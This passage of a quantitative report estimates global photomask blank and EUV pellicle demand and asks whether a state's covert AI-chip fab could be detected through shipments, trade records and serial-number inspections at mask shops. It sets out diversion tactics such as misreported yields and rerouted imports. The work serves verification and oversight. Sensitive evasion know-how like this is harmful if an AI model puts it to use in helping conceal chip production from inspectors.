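| EUV masks per die | 14 | 18 | 22 |
| Copies of each mask | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Blanks for logic dies | 1,600 | 6,200 | 20,300 |
| Blanks for memory chips | 130 | 660 | 1,850 |
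| Blanks to replace worn masks | 280 | 840 | 1,700 |
| Blanks for development | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| **Total** | **2,500** | **9,700** | **27,900** |

Memory makers use EUV on fewer layers and launch fewer designs, but they print each design on many scanners at once. The memory row is based on 20 to 40 new chips a year, three to seven EUV masks per chip, and two to six copies of each mask.

Wear adds little. If 300 EUV scanners are running worldwide and each prints 1,400 wafers a day all year, the speed Chen assumes, they would make about 150 million exposures a year. If a mask lasts 200,000 wafers, that would wear out around 770 masks, for memory and logic together. The low case assumes a mask lasts 600,000 wafers, and the high case assumes 100,000.

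Development is the second least certain entry, after the number of dies. Akiki said in 2018 that blanks for engineering and evaluation were a high percentage of demand, but that was before most chipmakers had started mass production with EUV. HOYA wrote in the synopsis of its 2026 report that research demand has recently grown again as AI chips have become more varied.

The low case is too low, because it is below the 3,800 blanks that mask makers used in 2018–19. The high case requires every input to be high at once. The central case of 9,700 is within the ranges estimated from the surveys and from revenue, but the number of dies is a guess, so this agreement is only mildly reassuring.

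### How much the market moves

Shipments change a lot from year to year even without a hidden fab. The same ten companies reported the 27% rise in masks in 2017–18, so a change in survey respondents can't explain it. HOYA's blank sales have changed by as much. The growth rates below are relative to the same period a year earlier, and most exclude currency effects.

| Period | Growth in HOYA's blank sales |
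|---|---|
| Year to March 2025 | 35% |
| Year to March 2026 | 14% |
| April to June 2025 | 10% |
| January to March 2026 | 17% |
| April to June 2026 | 18% |

HOYA's *Information Technology Domain* attributes the 35% jump partly to a rebound after customers had adjusted their inventories the year before. Segment revenue fell from ¥244 billion to ¥228 billion in the adjustment year, then rose to ¥311 billion. Mask shops had been using up blanks they already had and buying fewer, then went back to buying normally. Shipments can therefore rise by a third in a year when mask production rises much less, and an analyst who compares masks with blank sales in a single year may find a gap of tens of thousands of plates caused only by inventory changes.

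HOYA also has trouble predicting its own sales. In April 2026 it kept its earlier forecast that EUV blank sales would grow 10% to 15% in the year to March 2027, but by the end of July it expected about 20%. Ikeda had said in April that demand for EUV blanks fluctuates from quarter to quarter.

Some of this growth comes from higher prices rather than more blanks. Ikeda said that both were contributing but that changes in the mix of products make them hard to separate precisely. He also said that making more high-grade blanks generally reduces how many a plant can make, unless it gets better at avoiding defects. A 20% rise in sales might therefore mean 5% more blanks or 15% more.

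Capacity limits how fast EUV shipments can grow. HOYA expects its EUV blank sales to grow by more than 10% a year over the medium term and is building a second plant next to its existing one in Singapore, at an initial cost of about ¥42 billion. The plant is due to open in the year to March 2029 and is meant to meet rising demand from existing customers, according to HOYA's *Highlights of FY2025*. AGC makes its EUV blanks at a single site in Fukushima, Japan, where it planned to increase capacity by 30% in 2024, according to PolicyRisk's *AGC Electronics EUV Photomask Blank Plant (Koriyama)*. That page cites AGC and is more plausible than PolicyRisk's page on HOYA.

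### Blank makers in China

World estimates are weakest for the makers a hidden fab might be most likely to buy from. MarketPublishers names eight leading blank makers, two of them Chinese. One is Changzhou Fusion New Material, which it lists together with South Korea's SK Enpulse. The other is ShenZhen Longtu Photomask, whose main business is masks. The others include HOYA, AGC, S&S Tech and Shin-Etsu. The public summary doesn't include each company's production or the grades it can make.

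It is fairly clear who supplies EUV blanks. *Global EUV Mask Blanks Supply, Demand and Key Producers* describes HOYA and AGC as the only companies able to deliver them commercially. The Chinese progress it cites is materials research at institutes such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Microelectronics.

The evidence for DUV is only indirect. HOYA says demand from China helped its DUV blank sales grow in the year to March 2026. It also says its DUV sales are shifting from low-end to mid-range blanks and from mid-range to high-end ones, but it doesn't say how much of this shift is due to Chinese customers. Chinese mask shops would have less reason to buy more from HOYA if domestic suppliers could provide everything they needed. They might also have been stockpiling in case of new export controls.

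Most likely, Chinese companies can supply simple blanks for coarse layers, but Chinese mask shops still import many of the phase-shift blanks for immersion layers. No public source confirms this, and it could change within a few years. World totals may also leave out blanks that Chinese companies make and sell at home, because outsiders build those totals mainly from the reports of Japanese and Korean suppliers and from surveys that Chinese mask makers may not have answered.

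### The ranges

| Blanks shipped in a year, around 2025 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blanks for chip masks | 650,000 | 800,000 | 1,100,000 |
| DUV blanks for masks not written by laser | 170,000 | 210,000 | 290,000 |
| EUV blanks | 7,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |

The central figure for all blanks is based on the 638,000 used in 2018–19, assuming that the survey covered 80% of the world and that use has not grown since. The second row is 26% of the first because 26% of the masks in the 2018 survey were made without laser writers. That share has probably risen as chip features have become finer. But the row includes several grades of blank, so fewer are good enough for immersion layers than the row shows.

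The EUV range draws on all the estimates above: 8,700 to 14,400 from extending the surveys, 7,300 to 19,000 from revenue, and a central estimate of 9,700 from counting designs. These estimates are not fully independent, because HOYA's growth rates affect both the extended surveys and the revenue estimate.

The estimate of 12,000 EUV blanks may be too high. At a yield of 91%, that many blanks would become about 11,000 masks. At $500,000 each, the figure in Kasprowicz's old cost model, those masks would be worth $5.5 billion, about the same as SEMI's estimate for masks of every kind in 2024. EUV masks may now cost much less, and Jeon suspects that SEMI undercounts masks made in chipmakers' own shops. If neither is true, the number of EUV blanks is nearer 7,000.

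## Pellicles: a purchase that can grow with output

A fab's pellicle purchases might rise with its output, though its blank purchases hardly do. An EUV pellicle can wear out in days or weeks and then has to be replaced, so a fab that prints more wafers has to buy more pellicles. How closely purchases follow output depends on how long a pellicle lasts and whether the fab uses pellicles at all.

### DUV and EUV pellicles

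A DUV pellicle is a polymer film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. It transmits nearly all the light and barely warms up, so it usually stays in place until the mask needs cleaning. It is also cheap, at about $600 according to SemiWiki. TrendForce's *Samsung Accelerates Taylor Fab Ramp-Up, Domestic EUV Pellicles Reportedly Enter U.S. Line* (2026) gives a few hundred thousand won for most types and about 1 million won (roughly $700) for the most expensive.

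A polymer film of that thickness would absorb EUV light, so an EUV pellicle has to be a membrane only tens of nanometres thick, covering about 11 by 14 cm. In AnandTech's *EUV Pellicles Ready For Fabs, Expected to Boost Chip Yields and Sizes*, Emily Gallagher of the Belgian research centre imec said that such thin membranes are usually too weak to support themselves at the required size. They also have to withstand the pressure changes as the scanner pumps air out and lets it back in.

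The light crosses the pellicle twice, on its way to the mask and on its way back. A pellicle that transmits 92% of the light per crossing therefore transmits about 85% (0.92²) over both, and one that transmits 95% per crossing transmits about 90%. The scanner has to expose each wafer for longer to make up for the lost light.

Many EUV pellicles use a metal silicide, a compound of a metal and silicon. Several suppliers are moving to carbon nanotubes, hollow threads of carbon a few nanometres wide that form an open mesh. Timmermans, Brems and Gallagher (2024) report transmission above 95% for imec's version.

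The membrane heats up as it absorbs light. The scanner also contains hydrogen, which keeps its mirrors clean but becomes reactive under EUV light and slowly turns the nanotubes' carbon into gases such as methane. *Latest Developments in CNT Pellicle Technology for EUV Lithography* (2026), by the Japanese adhesive-film maker LINTEC, reports that this erosion is fastest at around 300 to 400°C and almost stops above 900°C. The cooler edge of a pellicle can therefore wear faster than its hot centre. LINTEC has thickened the edge and developed a protective coating, although coatings generally absorb some light.

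EUV pellicles cost dozens of times as much as DUV ones, but published prices vary widely. The Asia Business Daily quotes a 2024 estimate of 20 to 30 million won. *Samsung does not use EUV pellicles* (Chen, 2025) reposts a report that Samsung and the Korean supplier FST were discussing a price under 50 million won. TrendForce gives more than 60 million won. At about 1,400 won to the dollar, these figures run from $14,000 to $43,000. SemiWiki's figure of nearly $30,000 is around the middle.

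### How many wafers a pellicle survives

Published pellicle lifetimes are given in hours, days or wafers, and converting between them takes some guesswork. According to Chen, S&S Tech found that a metal silicide pellicle ruptured after 5 hours of exposure at 400 watts, the power of a recent EUV light source, while a nanotube pellicle lasted 13 hours. Chen also cites a report that TSMC was reluctant to use EUV pellicles because it would have to replace them every three or four days.

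silentvalue, in *CNT Pellicles Explained*, gives figures in wafers. The author, an investor with a stake in the industry's growth, cites a late-2025 paper related to ASML that put the life of nanotube pellicles at about 5,000 wafers, and says some sources give up to 20,000, often from tests outside a scanner.

The table converts hours to wafers at 220 an hour, roughly the current speed of ASML's scanners according to Finviz's *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind*. It converts days to wafers at 1,400 a day, the rate Chen assumes for a scanner in actual use.

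| Evidence | Reported life | Approximate wafers |
|---|---|---|
| S&S Tech, metal silicide | 5 hours | 1,100 |
| S&S Tech, nanotubes | 13 hours | 2,900 |
| Report on TSMC | 3–4 days | 4,200–5,600 |
| Paper related to ASML | 5,000 wafers | 5,000 |
| Tests outside a scanner | up to 20,000 exposures | up to 20,000 |

The lifetimes in hours may be too low. If a test lights one spot continuously, it wears the membrane faster than a scanner does, because a scanner sweeps a narrow band of light across the mask and each spot is dark most of the time.

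TSMC says its own pellicles give 4.5 times the output of commercial ones and last four times as long (Shilov 2024, *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*). If commercial pellicles last 5,000 wafers, TSMC's would last about 22,000. The company doesn't disclose how it achieved this or which products it compared. In trials on production wafers, pellicles have lasted from about 5,000 to 50,000 wafers, depending on the membrane, the scanner's power and the resist.

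A pellicle life of 10,000 wafers is a reasonable central assumption, with 5,000 and 50,000 as the limits. It could get shorter as light sources become more powerful. *Towards a 1000W-compatible EUV pellicle* (2024) describes plans for sources of 800 or even 1,000 watts. S&S Tech's *Investors Relations* (2026) presentation lists a 400-watt pellicle in pre-production and a 600-watt one still in development.

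### The formula

If Wᵢ is the number of wafers that a fab exposes through mask i in a year, and Lᵢ is the number of wafers that one pellicle survives on that mask, the fab's yearly pellicle demand is

P = Σ max(1, Wᵢ / Lᵢ)

where the sum covers every mask that has a pellicle. The 1 is there because even a mask that prints very few wafers needs one pellicle. A duplicate counts as a separate mask with its own share of the wafers, so it adds little to P unless the masks are lightly used.

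The fab in the earlier example runs 10,000 wafers a month through one set of 20 EUV masks. Each mask prints 120,000 wafers a year, so the set makes 2.4 million exposures a year. The costs below use SemiWiki's price of about $30,000 per pellicle.

| Wafers per EUV pellicle | Time between changes | Pellicles a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 weeks | 480 | $14.4 million |
| 10,000 | 1 month | 240 | $7.2 million |
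| 20,000 | 2 months | 120 | $3.6 million |
| 50,000 | 5 months | 48 | $1.4 million |
| 200,000 | over a year | 20 | $0.6 million |

With pellicles that triple the life of its masks, this fab would use about 26 EUV blanks in its first year. It would use 240 pellicles in the central case, more than nine times as many. The difference widens as output grows.

| Wafers a month, one design | EUV pellicles a year | EUV blanks, first year |
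|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 240 | 26 |
| 20,000 | 480 | 31 |
| 40,000 | 960 | 40 |

An inspector who knew how many pellicles a fab bought could use the formula to estimate how many wafers it printed. A fab that used 240 in a year on a design with 20 EUV masks, each pellicle lasting 10,000 wafers, must have printed about 240 × 10,000 / 20 = 120,000 wafers. But if the pellicles could last anywhere from 5,000 to 50,000 wafers, the fab could have printed anywhere from 60,000 to 600,000. The inspector would need the fab's replacement records, or a good measurement of how long that pellicle product lasts, to narrow the range.

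Pellicle purchases also don't grow with output at a small fab. The single-design fab with EUV needs only about 3,200 wafers to make 100,000 H100-equivalents, too few to wear out its first pellicles, so it would buy 20, plus perhaps a few spares. To make a million H100-equivalents, which takes 32,000 wafers, it would buy 64.

The 60 DUV masks in the same set add little to pellicle demand. If each DUV pellicle lasted 100,000 wafers, a cautious guess, the fab would need 72 a year at 10,000 wafers a month, and a DUV-only fab with 90 masks would need 108. If pellicles lasted longer, these numbers would fall to 60 and 90, one for each mask. A DUV-only fab's pellicle purchases would be only a slightly better guide to its output than its blank purchases.

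### World shipments

For DUV, the best guide to pellicle use is the number of masks. The central estimate of 800,000 blanks a year implies about 750,000 masks. Most of these need a pellicle, and some need another after cleaning, so the world probably uses between 500,000 and 1 million DUV pellicles a year. Mitsui Chemicals calls itself a leader in the most advanced ones, and Shin-Etsu is another established supplier. Neither seems to publish its volumes.

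The Asia Business Daily reports a broker's assumption of 15,000 EUV pellicles, described as 5% of pellicles. This implies only 300,000 pellicles in total, but the 5% might refer to one company's sales or to part of the market, so the figure is weak evidence against the estimate from masks.

Mitsui Chemicals seems to be the only EUV pellicle supplier that has published its own capacity figure. It announced a nanotube pellicle line with a planned capacity of 5,000 sheets a year, which it expected to finish building in December 2025. This figure doesn't show how many pellicles the company has sold. Mitsui also makes silicon-based EUV pellicles under a licence from ASML, but its announcement that commercial production had started gave no volume (Mitsui Chemicals, 2021).

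The other figures are softer.

| Supplier | Published figure for EUV pellicles | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Mitsui Chemicals | 5,000 a year | Company's plan for a new line |
| LINTEC | about 10,000 a year | Press report of a plan |
| FST | 200–480 a year per reactor | Outside analyst's estimate |
| S&S Tech | none | Company says sales are in progress |
| TSMC, for its own use | none | Press reports of in-house production |

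The LINTEC figure comes from TrendForce's *Japan's Adhesive Tape Firm Lintec Targets EUV Pellicles* (2026), which relays a report that the company would invest about ¥7 billion and start mass production as early as 2026. The FST figure is an analyst's estimate of what one reactor can make, quoted in *Canatu*, a thread on an investor forum. Canatu is a Finnish company that makes reactors for growing nanotube films and has licensed FST to produce pellicles with one.

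These estimates aren't very consistent. silentvalue calculates that Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, would need about 2,000 pellicles a year, based on 50,000 wafers a month, 25 EUV layers and a pellicle life of 7,500 wafers. That is the output of four to ten reactors. According to the report that Chen reposted, Samsung plans to put pellicles on only some of its EUV layers, so the real number would be lower.

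World pellicle demand can also be roughly estimated from scanner use. The earlier estimate of 300 scanners running at 1,400 wafers a day gives about 150 million EUV exposures a year, but the share of these that go through pellicles is a guess.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of exposures with a pellicle | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Wafers per pellicle | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| EUV pellicles used a year | 1,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

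All three totals would nearly triple if scanners averaged 4,000 wafers a day, the speed that silentvalue gives for today's machines. The central estimate equals the planned capacity of Mitsui's new line alone, which suggests either that suppliers expect use to grow quickly or that the estimate is too low.

Sales figures would miss pellicles that chipmakers make for themselves. Chen and Li report in *TSMC turns legacy fabs into EUV pellicle powerhouse* that TSMC is converting older plants to make its own pellicles. TSMC had 56% of the world's EUV scanners in 2024, so much of the world's pellicle use might never appear as a sale.

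A hidden fab could do the same on a smaller scale. One reactor making 200 to 480 nanotube films a year could supply all the pellicles for the 10,000-wafer fab in the central case, if the state could also make the frames, coatings and inspection machines. Reactor sales would then be more informative than pellicle sales. Electronics Era reports that FST owes Canatu a royalty on every nanotube pellicle sold, so an inspector might also ask Canatu for its royalty records and compare them with FST's own count.

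### Running without pellicles

A fab can use EUV lithography without buying pellicles. Samsung had done so for years by September 2025, according to the report that Chen reposted, cleaning or discarding masks that got dirty. It operates more than 70 EUV scanners, second only to TSMC.

Sources conflict on TSMC's use of pellicles. TrendForce relays a report that TSMC began introducing metal silicide pellicles from Mitsui in 2019, two years before Mitsui announced commercial production. TSMC describes using EUV masks without pellicles, which wastes less light, and keeping them clean with its dry method. It says the method has raised the share of time its masks are in use by more than 80% since 2018. According to Chen, TSMC said in 2023 that it had just completed its facilities for EUV pellicles but was not yet using them in production. Its claims a year later about longer-lasting pellicles suggest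 it now uses them on at least some layers.

Without pellicles, a fab has to keep checking printed wafers for defects caused by particles on the mask, which Chen says it might need to do every 100 wafers or so. The loss from a particle depends on how many chips fit in the area that the scanner exposes at once. A particle spoils one in eight chips if the area holds eight phone chips, but it can spoil every chip on the wafer if the area holds one large AI processor.

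Suppose that a harmful particle lands on a mask once every F wafers and that the fab checks a wafer every n wafers. On average, the particle lands halfway between two checks and spoils n/2 wafers. With k dies in the exposed area, one layer then spoils a share n / (2kF) of the dies. For a chip with E EUV layers, the total share lost is

1 − (1 − n / (2kF))^E

The table applies this to 20 EUV layers. The two particle rates are the ones that ASML set as a target and Micron assumed.

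| Wafers per harmful particle | Wafers between checks | One die per exposure | Two dies | Eight dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 40% | 22% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 64% | 40% | 12% |

Real losses could be smaller. Many particles land where they do no harm, and large AI processors usually have some spare cores, so a defect in one core need not ruin the die. The fab can also hold wafers back until it has checked one, then strip the resist and print the layer again if it finds a defect. It loses the wafers only if it has already etched them. But SK hynix once reported up to one new particle a day. If all those particles were harmful, a chipmaker running 1,400 wafers a day with one die per exposure would lose about half its output, even with a check every 100 wafers.

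For a commercial fab making large AI dies, the pellicle itself is cheap. The 10,000-wafer fab would make about 3.8 million good dies a year, so avoiding a 5% to 10% loss would save roughly 190,000 to 360,000 of them. The $7.2 million of pellicles would therefore cost $20 to $40 per die saved, which is very little for an AI processor.

The larger drawback is lost light. A pellicle that transmits 92% to 95% removes 10% to 15% of the light over both crossings. This slows the scanner by somewhat less, because the machine also spends time moving and aligning wafers. At a fab short of scanner time, the slowdown loses about as much output as particles would without a pellicle, if the fab checks for them every 100 wafers. For a one-die exposure, a pellicle is therefore a close call if the fab can check that often, and clearly worthwhile if it can't. With eight small dies per exposure, going without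 makes more sense.

A hidden fab has other reasons to go without pellicles. A broken pellicle can scatter fragments inside the scanner and stop it for days, and a state that obtained EUV scanners illegally might not get replacement parts. Pellicle orders could also reveal the fab. If the fab has few wafers to print, it can hold them back for checks.

The number of checks grows with output. A fab processing 10,000 wafers a month, with 20 EUV layers and a check every 100 wafers, would need 24,000 checks a year, or about 66 a day, each covering an exposure of more than 800 mm². That takes a lot of inspection capacity, so a fab this large would probably want pellicles on at least its most sensitive layers. A fab making 100,000 H100-equivalents a year would need fewer than two checks a day and would find about six harmful particles a year. It could easily do without the 20 pellicles it would otherwise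 buy.

But a fab without pellicles needs more blanks. Under the earlier assumptions about cleaning, the 10,000-wafer fab would wear out 9 to 22 more EUV blanks a year than it would with pellicles. If it also bought a duplicate of each EUV mask to use during cleaning, it would need another 22. With the duplicates, it would need 31 to 44 more EUV blanks in total and avoid buying about 240 pellicles.

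## Testing whether the hidden demand would show

A hidden fab buys the most blanks in the year it starts up, roughly 1,000 by the estimates above. An analyst could compare that number with world shipments, with one part of the market, or with what a particular mask shop normally buys.

### World totals

At a yield of 94%, the 558,834 masks in the eBeam Initiative's 2020 survey took about 594,500 blanks, so a hidden fab's 1,000 blanks would have been 0.17% of the total. The same 1,000 would be between 0.09% and 0.15% of the updated range of 650,000 to 1.1 million blanks a year.

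Ordinary changes in business move the total by far more than the fab would. The 27% rise that the eBeam Initiative (2018) reported in one year came to about 125,000 masks. The fab's demand would be hidden in quieter years too. SEMI (2026) reports that world revenue from chip materials of all kinds rose 6.8% in 2025, and the same percentage rise in blank shipments would be about 54,000 plates.

An analyst can explain some of these changes, for example by counting new fabs and chip launches or asking mask shops about their stocks. The test should use only what remains. Let S be the year's shipments and F the analyst's forecast, based on everything known about the legitimate market. The unexplained part is

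U = S − F

Without a hidden fab, U should be zero on average. Its standard deviation, σ, measures how far it typically strays. A hidden fab that buys h blanks raises U by h, so whether anyone would notice depends on

z = h / σ

The analyst picks a threshold and raises an alarm whenever U is above it. If U follows a normal distribution, a threshold of 1.645σ gives a false alarm in 5% of the years without a hidden fab, and a threshold of 2.33σ does so in 1%. The table shows how often each threshold would detect a hidden fab.

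| z | Chance of an alarm, 5% false alarms | Chance of an alarm, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no hidden fab) | 5% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 3% |
| 1 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 37% |
| 3.29 | 95% | 83% |

Nobody seems to have published σ for blank shipments. In the surveys, the number of masks changed by 27%, 2% and −7% in successive years, which has a standard deviation of about 18%, although the last two changes compare different groups of companies. Suppose that an analyst with good data can explain most of this and gets σ down to 5% of shipments, or 40,000 blanks. For a fab that takes 1,000,

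z = 1,000 / 40,000 = 0.025

The chance of an alarm is then 5.3%, compared with 5% if the fab didn't exist. To catch the fab 95% of the time, the analyst would have to know what shipments should have been to within about 300 blanks, or 0.04%. With σ at 40,000, hidden demand would have to reach about 132,000 blanks, as much as 120 start-up fabs would need, for the test to be that reliable.

Commercial market reports won't provide that precision. MarketPublishers' *Global Photomask Blank Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* puts 2025 production at 306,500 square metres, more than five times the sales volume in the same seller's other report on blanks. The two reports may count display plates differently, but their summaries don't show whether they do.

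Waiting for more data doesn't help much either. If the errors are independent from year to year, the combined z of n years grows with the square root of n, so a fab buying 1,000 blanks every year would become detectable after some 17,000 years. In practice the combined z might grow faster, because mask shops tend to run down their stocks the year after they build them up. But some errors don't cancel. The IAEA's glossary of nuclear safeguards distinguishes random errors, which shrink when inspectors repeat a measurement, from systematic ones, which don't. An analyst who leaves out the same Chinese suppliers every year makes a systematic error. A hidden fab that was already buying when the analyst built the forecast causes a similar problem, because its purchases look like part of normal demand.

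### Narrower totals

Looking at a smaller part of the market raises the fab's share of it. The table gives the central estimates, assuming the analyst can explain all but 5% of the total in each row. Every row uses the start-up fab's hidden demand except the last, which uses that of the fab running 10,000 wafers a month with EUV pellicles.

| What the analyst watches | Hidden demand | Yearly total | Share | z | σ needed for 95% detection |
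|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All blanks, DUV-only fab | 1,087 | 800,000 | 0.14% | 0.03 | 0.04% |
| Finer DUV blanks, DUV-only fab | 1,087 | 210,000 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.16% |
| EUV blanks, fab with EUV | 258 | 12,000 | 2.2% | 0.43 | 0.65% |
| Finer DUV blanks entering one country | 1,087 | 42,000 | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.8% |
| EUV pellicles | 240 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 0.96 | 1.5% |

The share rises 35-fold from the top row to the bottom row, but every z is below 1. Even the pellicle test would detect the fab only about a quarter of the time.

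The 5% assumption also becomes more generous further down the table, because unexplained changes in many buyers' purchases partly cancel in a large total. If N similar buyers each have unexplained purchases with a standard deviation of s blanks, and these are independent, σ for the whole group is s√N. Watching a tenth of the buyers then makes the fab's share ten times as large but z only about three times as large. If all the buyers move together, as they do in an industry slump, z rises tenfold. The actual increase is probably between threefold and tenfold.

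For finer DUV blanks, an agency could measure σ rather than assume it by fitting a forecast to the yearly immersion mask figures that TechInsights sells. If half of the 210,000 finer blanks are for immersion masks, and all of the fab's finer blanks are too, the fab's share of immersion blanks would be about 1%, double its share of all finer blanks. SEMI's *Photomask Characterization* charts the unit sales of independent mask shops by feature size. Those sales would be a useful smaller total if a hidden fab ordered its masks from an independent shop.

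The share is higher for EUV blanks, but it has been falling. The start-up fab's 258 blanks would have been nearly 7% of the roughly 3,800 that mask makers used in 2018–19, but would be only about 2% of today's market, or between 1.3% and 3.7% across the range of estimates for its size. Legitimate growth makes a fixed hidden demand harder to detect every year.

An unexplained part of 5% is optimistic for EUV. HOYA's forecast of its own EUV blank sales changed by at least 5% in three months, so outsiders are unlikely to do better. If the unexplained part is 10%, z falls to about 0.2. Market research is a poor substitute for suppliers' records here too. QYResearch's *EUV Mask Blanks* values the 2024 market at $259 million, less than half the figure from Valuates Reports. A constant error would cancel in year-to-year comparisons, but only if the source kept the same method.

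The row for one country assumes, for illustration, that the country takes a fifth of the world's finer DUV blanks, but the result depends heavily on the country. If a country normally imports 500 such blanks a year, an extra 1,087 would more than triple the total, and anyone who checked would notice. In a country with a large mask industry, the fab's demand would be only a few per cent of imports. A state planning a hidden fab in a country that imports few blanks could have the masks made in a country with a large mask industry and import them finished.

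Trade records can also mislead an analyst who watches only one route. According to Chinese customs data reported in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, China's direct imports of chipmaking machines from the United States fell by more than 34% to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. Over the same period, imports from Singapore rose by more than 17% to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. TrendForce reports that the three leading US toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025. The imports from all three countries could account for only about $11 billion of that, even if those companies had made every machine. Services revenue and mismatched periods may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from machines shipped from factories in other countries.

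Blanks could cause the same confusion. HOYA also makes EUV blanks in Singapore, so Japan's export records leave out some of HOYA's sales. An analyst would need the importing country's figures for imports from every country, in a customs category that separates chip blanks from display plates.

The fab's share of world pellicle use doesn't depend on how long a pellicle lasts, because pellicle life cancels out of the ratio, which reduces the uncertainty. The fab makes 2.4 million EUV exposures a year, 1.6% of the world's estimated 150 million. If a third of the world's exposures go through a pellicle, the fab's share of pellicle use is 4.8%. That share is 8% if only a fifth do and 3.2% if half do. A fab that doesn't use pellicles would avoid this test. At 1,000 wafers a month, the fab would need only 24 pellicles a year, about 0.5% of the total.

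### Sales to a single buyer

If the analyst can see each supplier's customer list, they can look for unknown buyers instead. An unknown mask shop's expected purchases are zero, and so is σ, so a single box of blanks is enough to start an inquiry. The single-design fab's 35 EUV blanks would be as conspicuous as the start-up fab's 258.

This works best for EUV, because HOYA and AGC could report every sale to an inspectorate. They must have few customers, since only ten or eleven companies answered the mask makers' surveys, and most of those made hardly any EUV masks. For makers of chipmaking machines and other upstream suppliers, Baker suggests accounting reports and procurement monitoring, and perhaps video cameras and continuous checks on everything that leaves the gate if the supplier is especially dominant. A blank plant would be dominant enough to qualify. Gate checks would matter because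 blank makers reject some of the plates they coat, and a supplier could report a good plate as a reject and sell it privately.

A state that knew about this monitoring would buy blanks through a mask shop that already orders them, rather than through an unknown company.

### A declared shop that passes plates on

The shop's purchases have to match its output, but the match depends on its yield, which outsiders can't observe. If a shop delivers G good masks, has a true yield of y and reports a lower yield of y′, the blanks it can divert without a gap in its books are

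G × (1/y′ − 1/y)

A shop that makes 20,000 good EUV masks a year at the 91% yield assumed so far uses 21,978 blanks. If it claims a yield of 90%, it can record 22,222 blanks as used and have 244 to spare. That is enough for eleven sets of 20 EUV masks, at 22 blanks a set, and nearly enough for the start-up fab.

No shop is that large. Even in the high estimate, the whole world uses only about 20,000 EUV blanks a year, so the example amounts to every EUV mask shop misreporting at once. The smaller shops in the next table are more realistic.

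| Good EUV masks a year | Blanks freed by reporting 90% instead of 91% | Sets of 20 EUV masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | half a set |
| 3,000 | 37 | 1.7 |
| 11,000 (about the whole world) | 134 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 244 | 11 |

At the shop making 3,000 masks, over a quarter of the world's output, one percentage point of yield frees 37 blanks, just enough for the single-design fab's first year. To supply the start-up fab, the shop would have to report a yield of 84%.

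An inspector would have to know what the yield should be to find this suspicious. Suppose the shop's true yield can change by two percentage points a year for innocent reasons, such as a harder mix of layers. That moves its blank use by about 74 plates, and chance moves it by about 18. The combined standard deviation is about 76, so z is 0.5 for the single-design fab and 3.4 for the start-up fab. From one shop's totals alone, an inspector would usually catch the start-up fab's diversion and miss the single-design fab's.

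Hidden demand for DUV blanks would be much harder to detect. The companies in the 2020 survey made about 56,000 masks each on average. A shop making 50,000 masks at a yield of 94% could free 572 blanks by reporting a yield of 93%, enough for about six full mask sets for a DUV-only fab. Freeing the 107 blanks for the single-design fab would take a misreport of only a fifth of a percentage point. The shop would need enough high-grade masks among the 50,000 to hide blanks of the right kind, but a shop that serves advanced fabs would have them.

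### Counting the plates

Inspectors can close most of this gap by following individual plates rather than totals. For any period, a shop's account is

gap = opening stock + blanks received − masks delivered − plates scrapped − closing stock

and the gap should be zero. A shop that passes plates on has to make one of the other terms false. Overstating scrap is the simplest way, and it is what the misreported yield amounts to.

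If every plate has a serial number, the shop has to say which plates it scrapped. If it must also keep or return the scrapped plates, it has to be able to present them. A shop making 3,000 EUV masks a year at 91% yield scraps about 297 plates. If it claims to have scrapped 332 in order to divert 35, it will have listed 35 serial numbers for plates it can't present.

The inspector doesn't have to look at all 332. The IAEA uses a standard formula for the number of items to sample from a group:

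n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items in the group, D is the number that would have to be missing for the diversion to matter, and β is the chance of failing to detect it that the inspector will accept. With N = 332, D = 35 and β = 10%, n is 22 after rounding up. An inspector who picked 22 serial numbers at random and asked to see those plates would have a 90% chance of choosing at least one that was gone.

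The same formula applies to the DUV shop. It scraps about 3,190 plates a year and would claim to have scrapped about 3,300 to hide 107. Checking 71 of the claimed plates gives the same 90% chance. Storing a year's scrap is easy, since 3,300 plates weigh about a tonne.

| Where plates are missing | Items in the group | Missing | Sample for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap at an EUV mask shop | 332 | 35 | 22 |
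| Scrap at a DUV mask shop | 3,298 | 107 | 71 |
| Stock of 1,000 EUV blanks, one set taken | 1,000 | 22 | 100 |
| Stock of 1,000 EUV blanks, start-up fab supplied | 1,000 | 258 | 9 |

A shop could try to fool the inspector with substitutes, such as an old plate engraved with the missing one's number. On EUV blanks, the flaws buried under the mirror are in different places on each blank, and the mask shop already needs a map of them. An inspector with the supplier's map could check that the plate is the right one. A DUV plate has no such built-in mark, but the inspector could at least measure its film and reject a cheap chromium plate substituted for a phase-shift one.

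The shop could also say that the plates had broken, gone out for repolishing or left for another site the day before. Baker's scheme for AI chips deals with the last excuse by requiring each site to hold its chips for a minimum time before shipping them, so that some are always there to inspect. A similar rule could require shops to keep scrapped plates, including the pieces of broken ones, until inspectors release them.

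Blanks can also leave a declared mask shop as finished masks. The shop could make the hidden fab's set and record it as a customer's test chip. Its scrap and yield records would then be accurate, so an inspector would have to check the delivered masks at the fab that supposedly received them. Inspectors would need to check worn masks too. A set that a declared fab retired with 10,000 wafers of life left could still print enough wafers for 100,000 H100-equivalents, which takes a DUV-only fab about 8,300.

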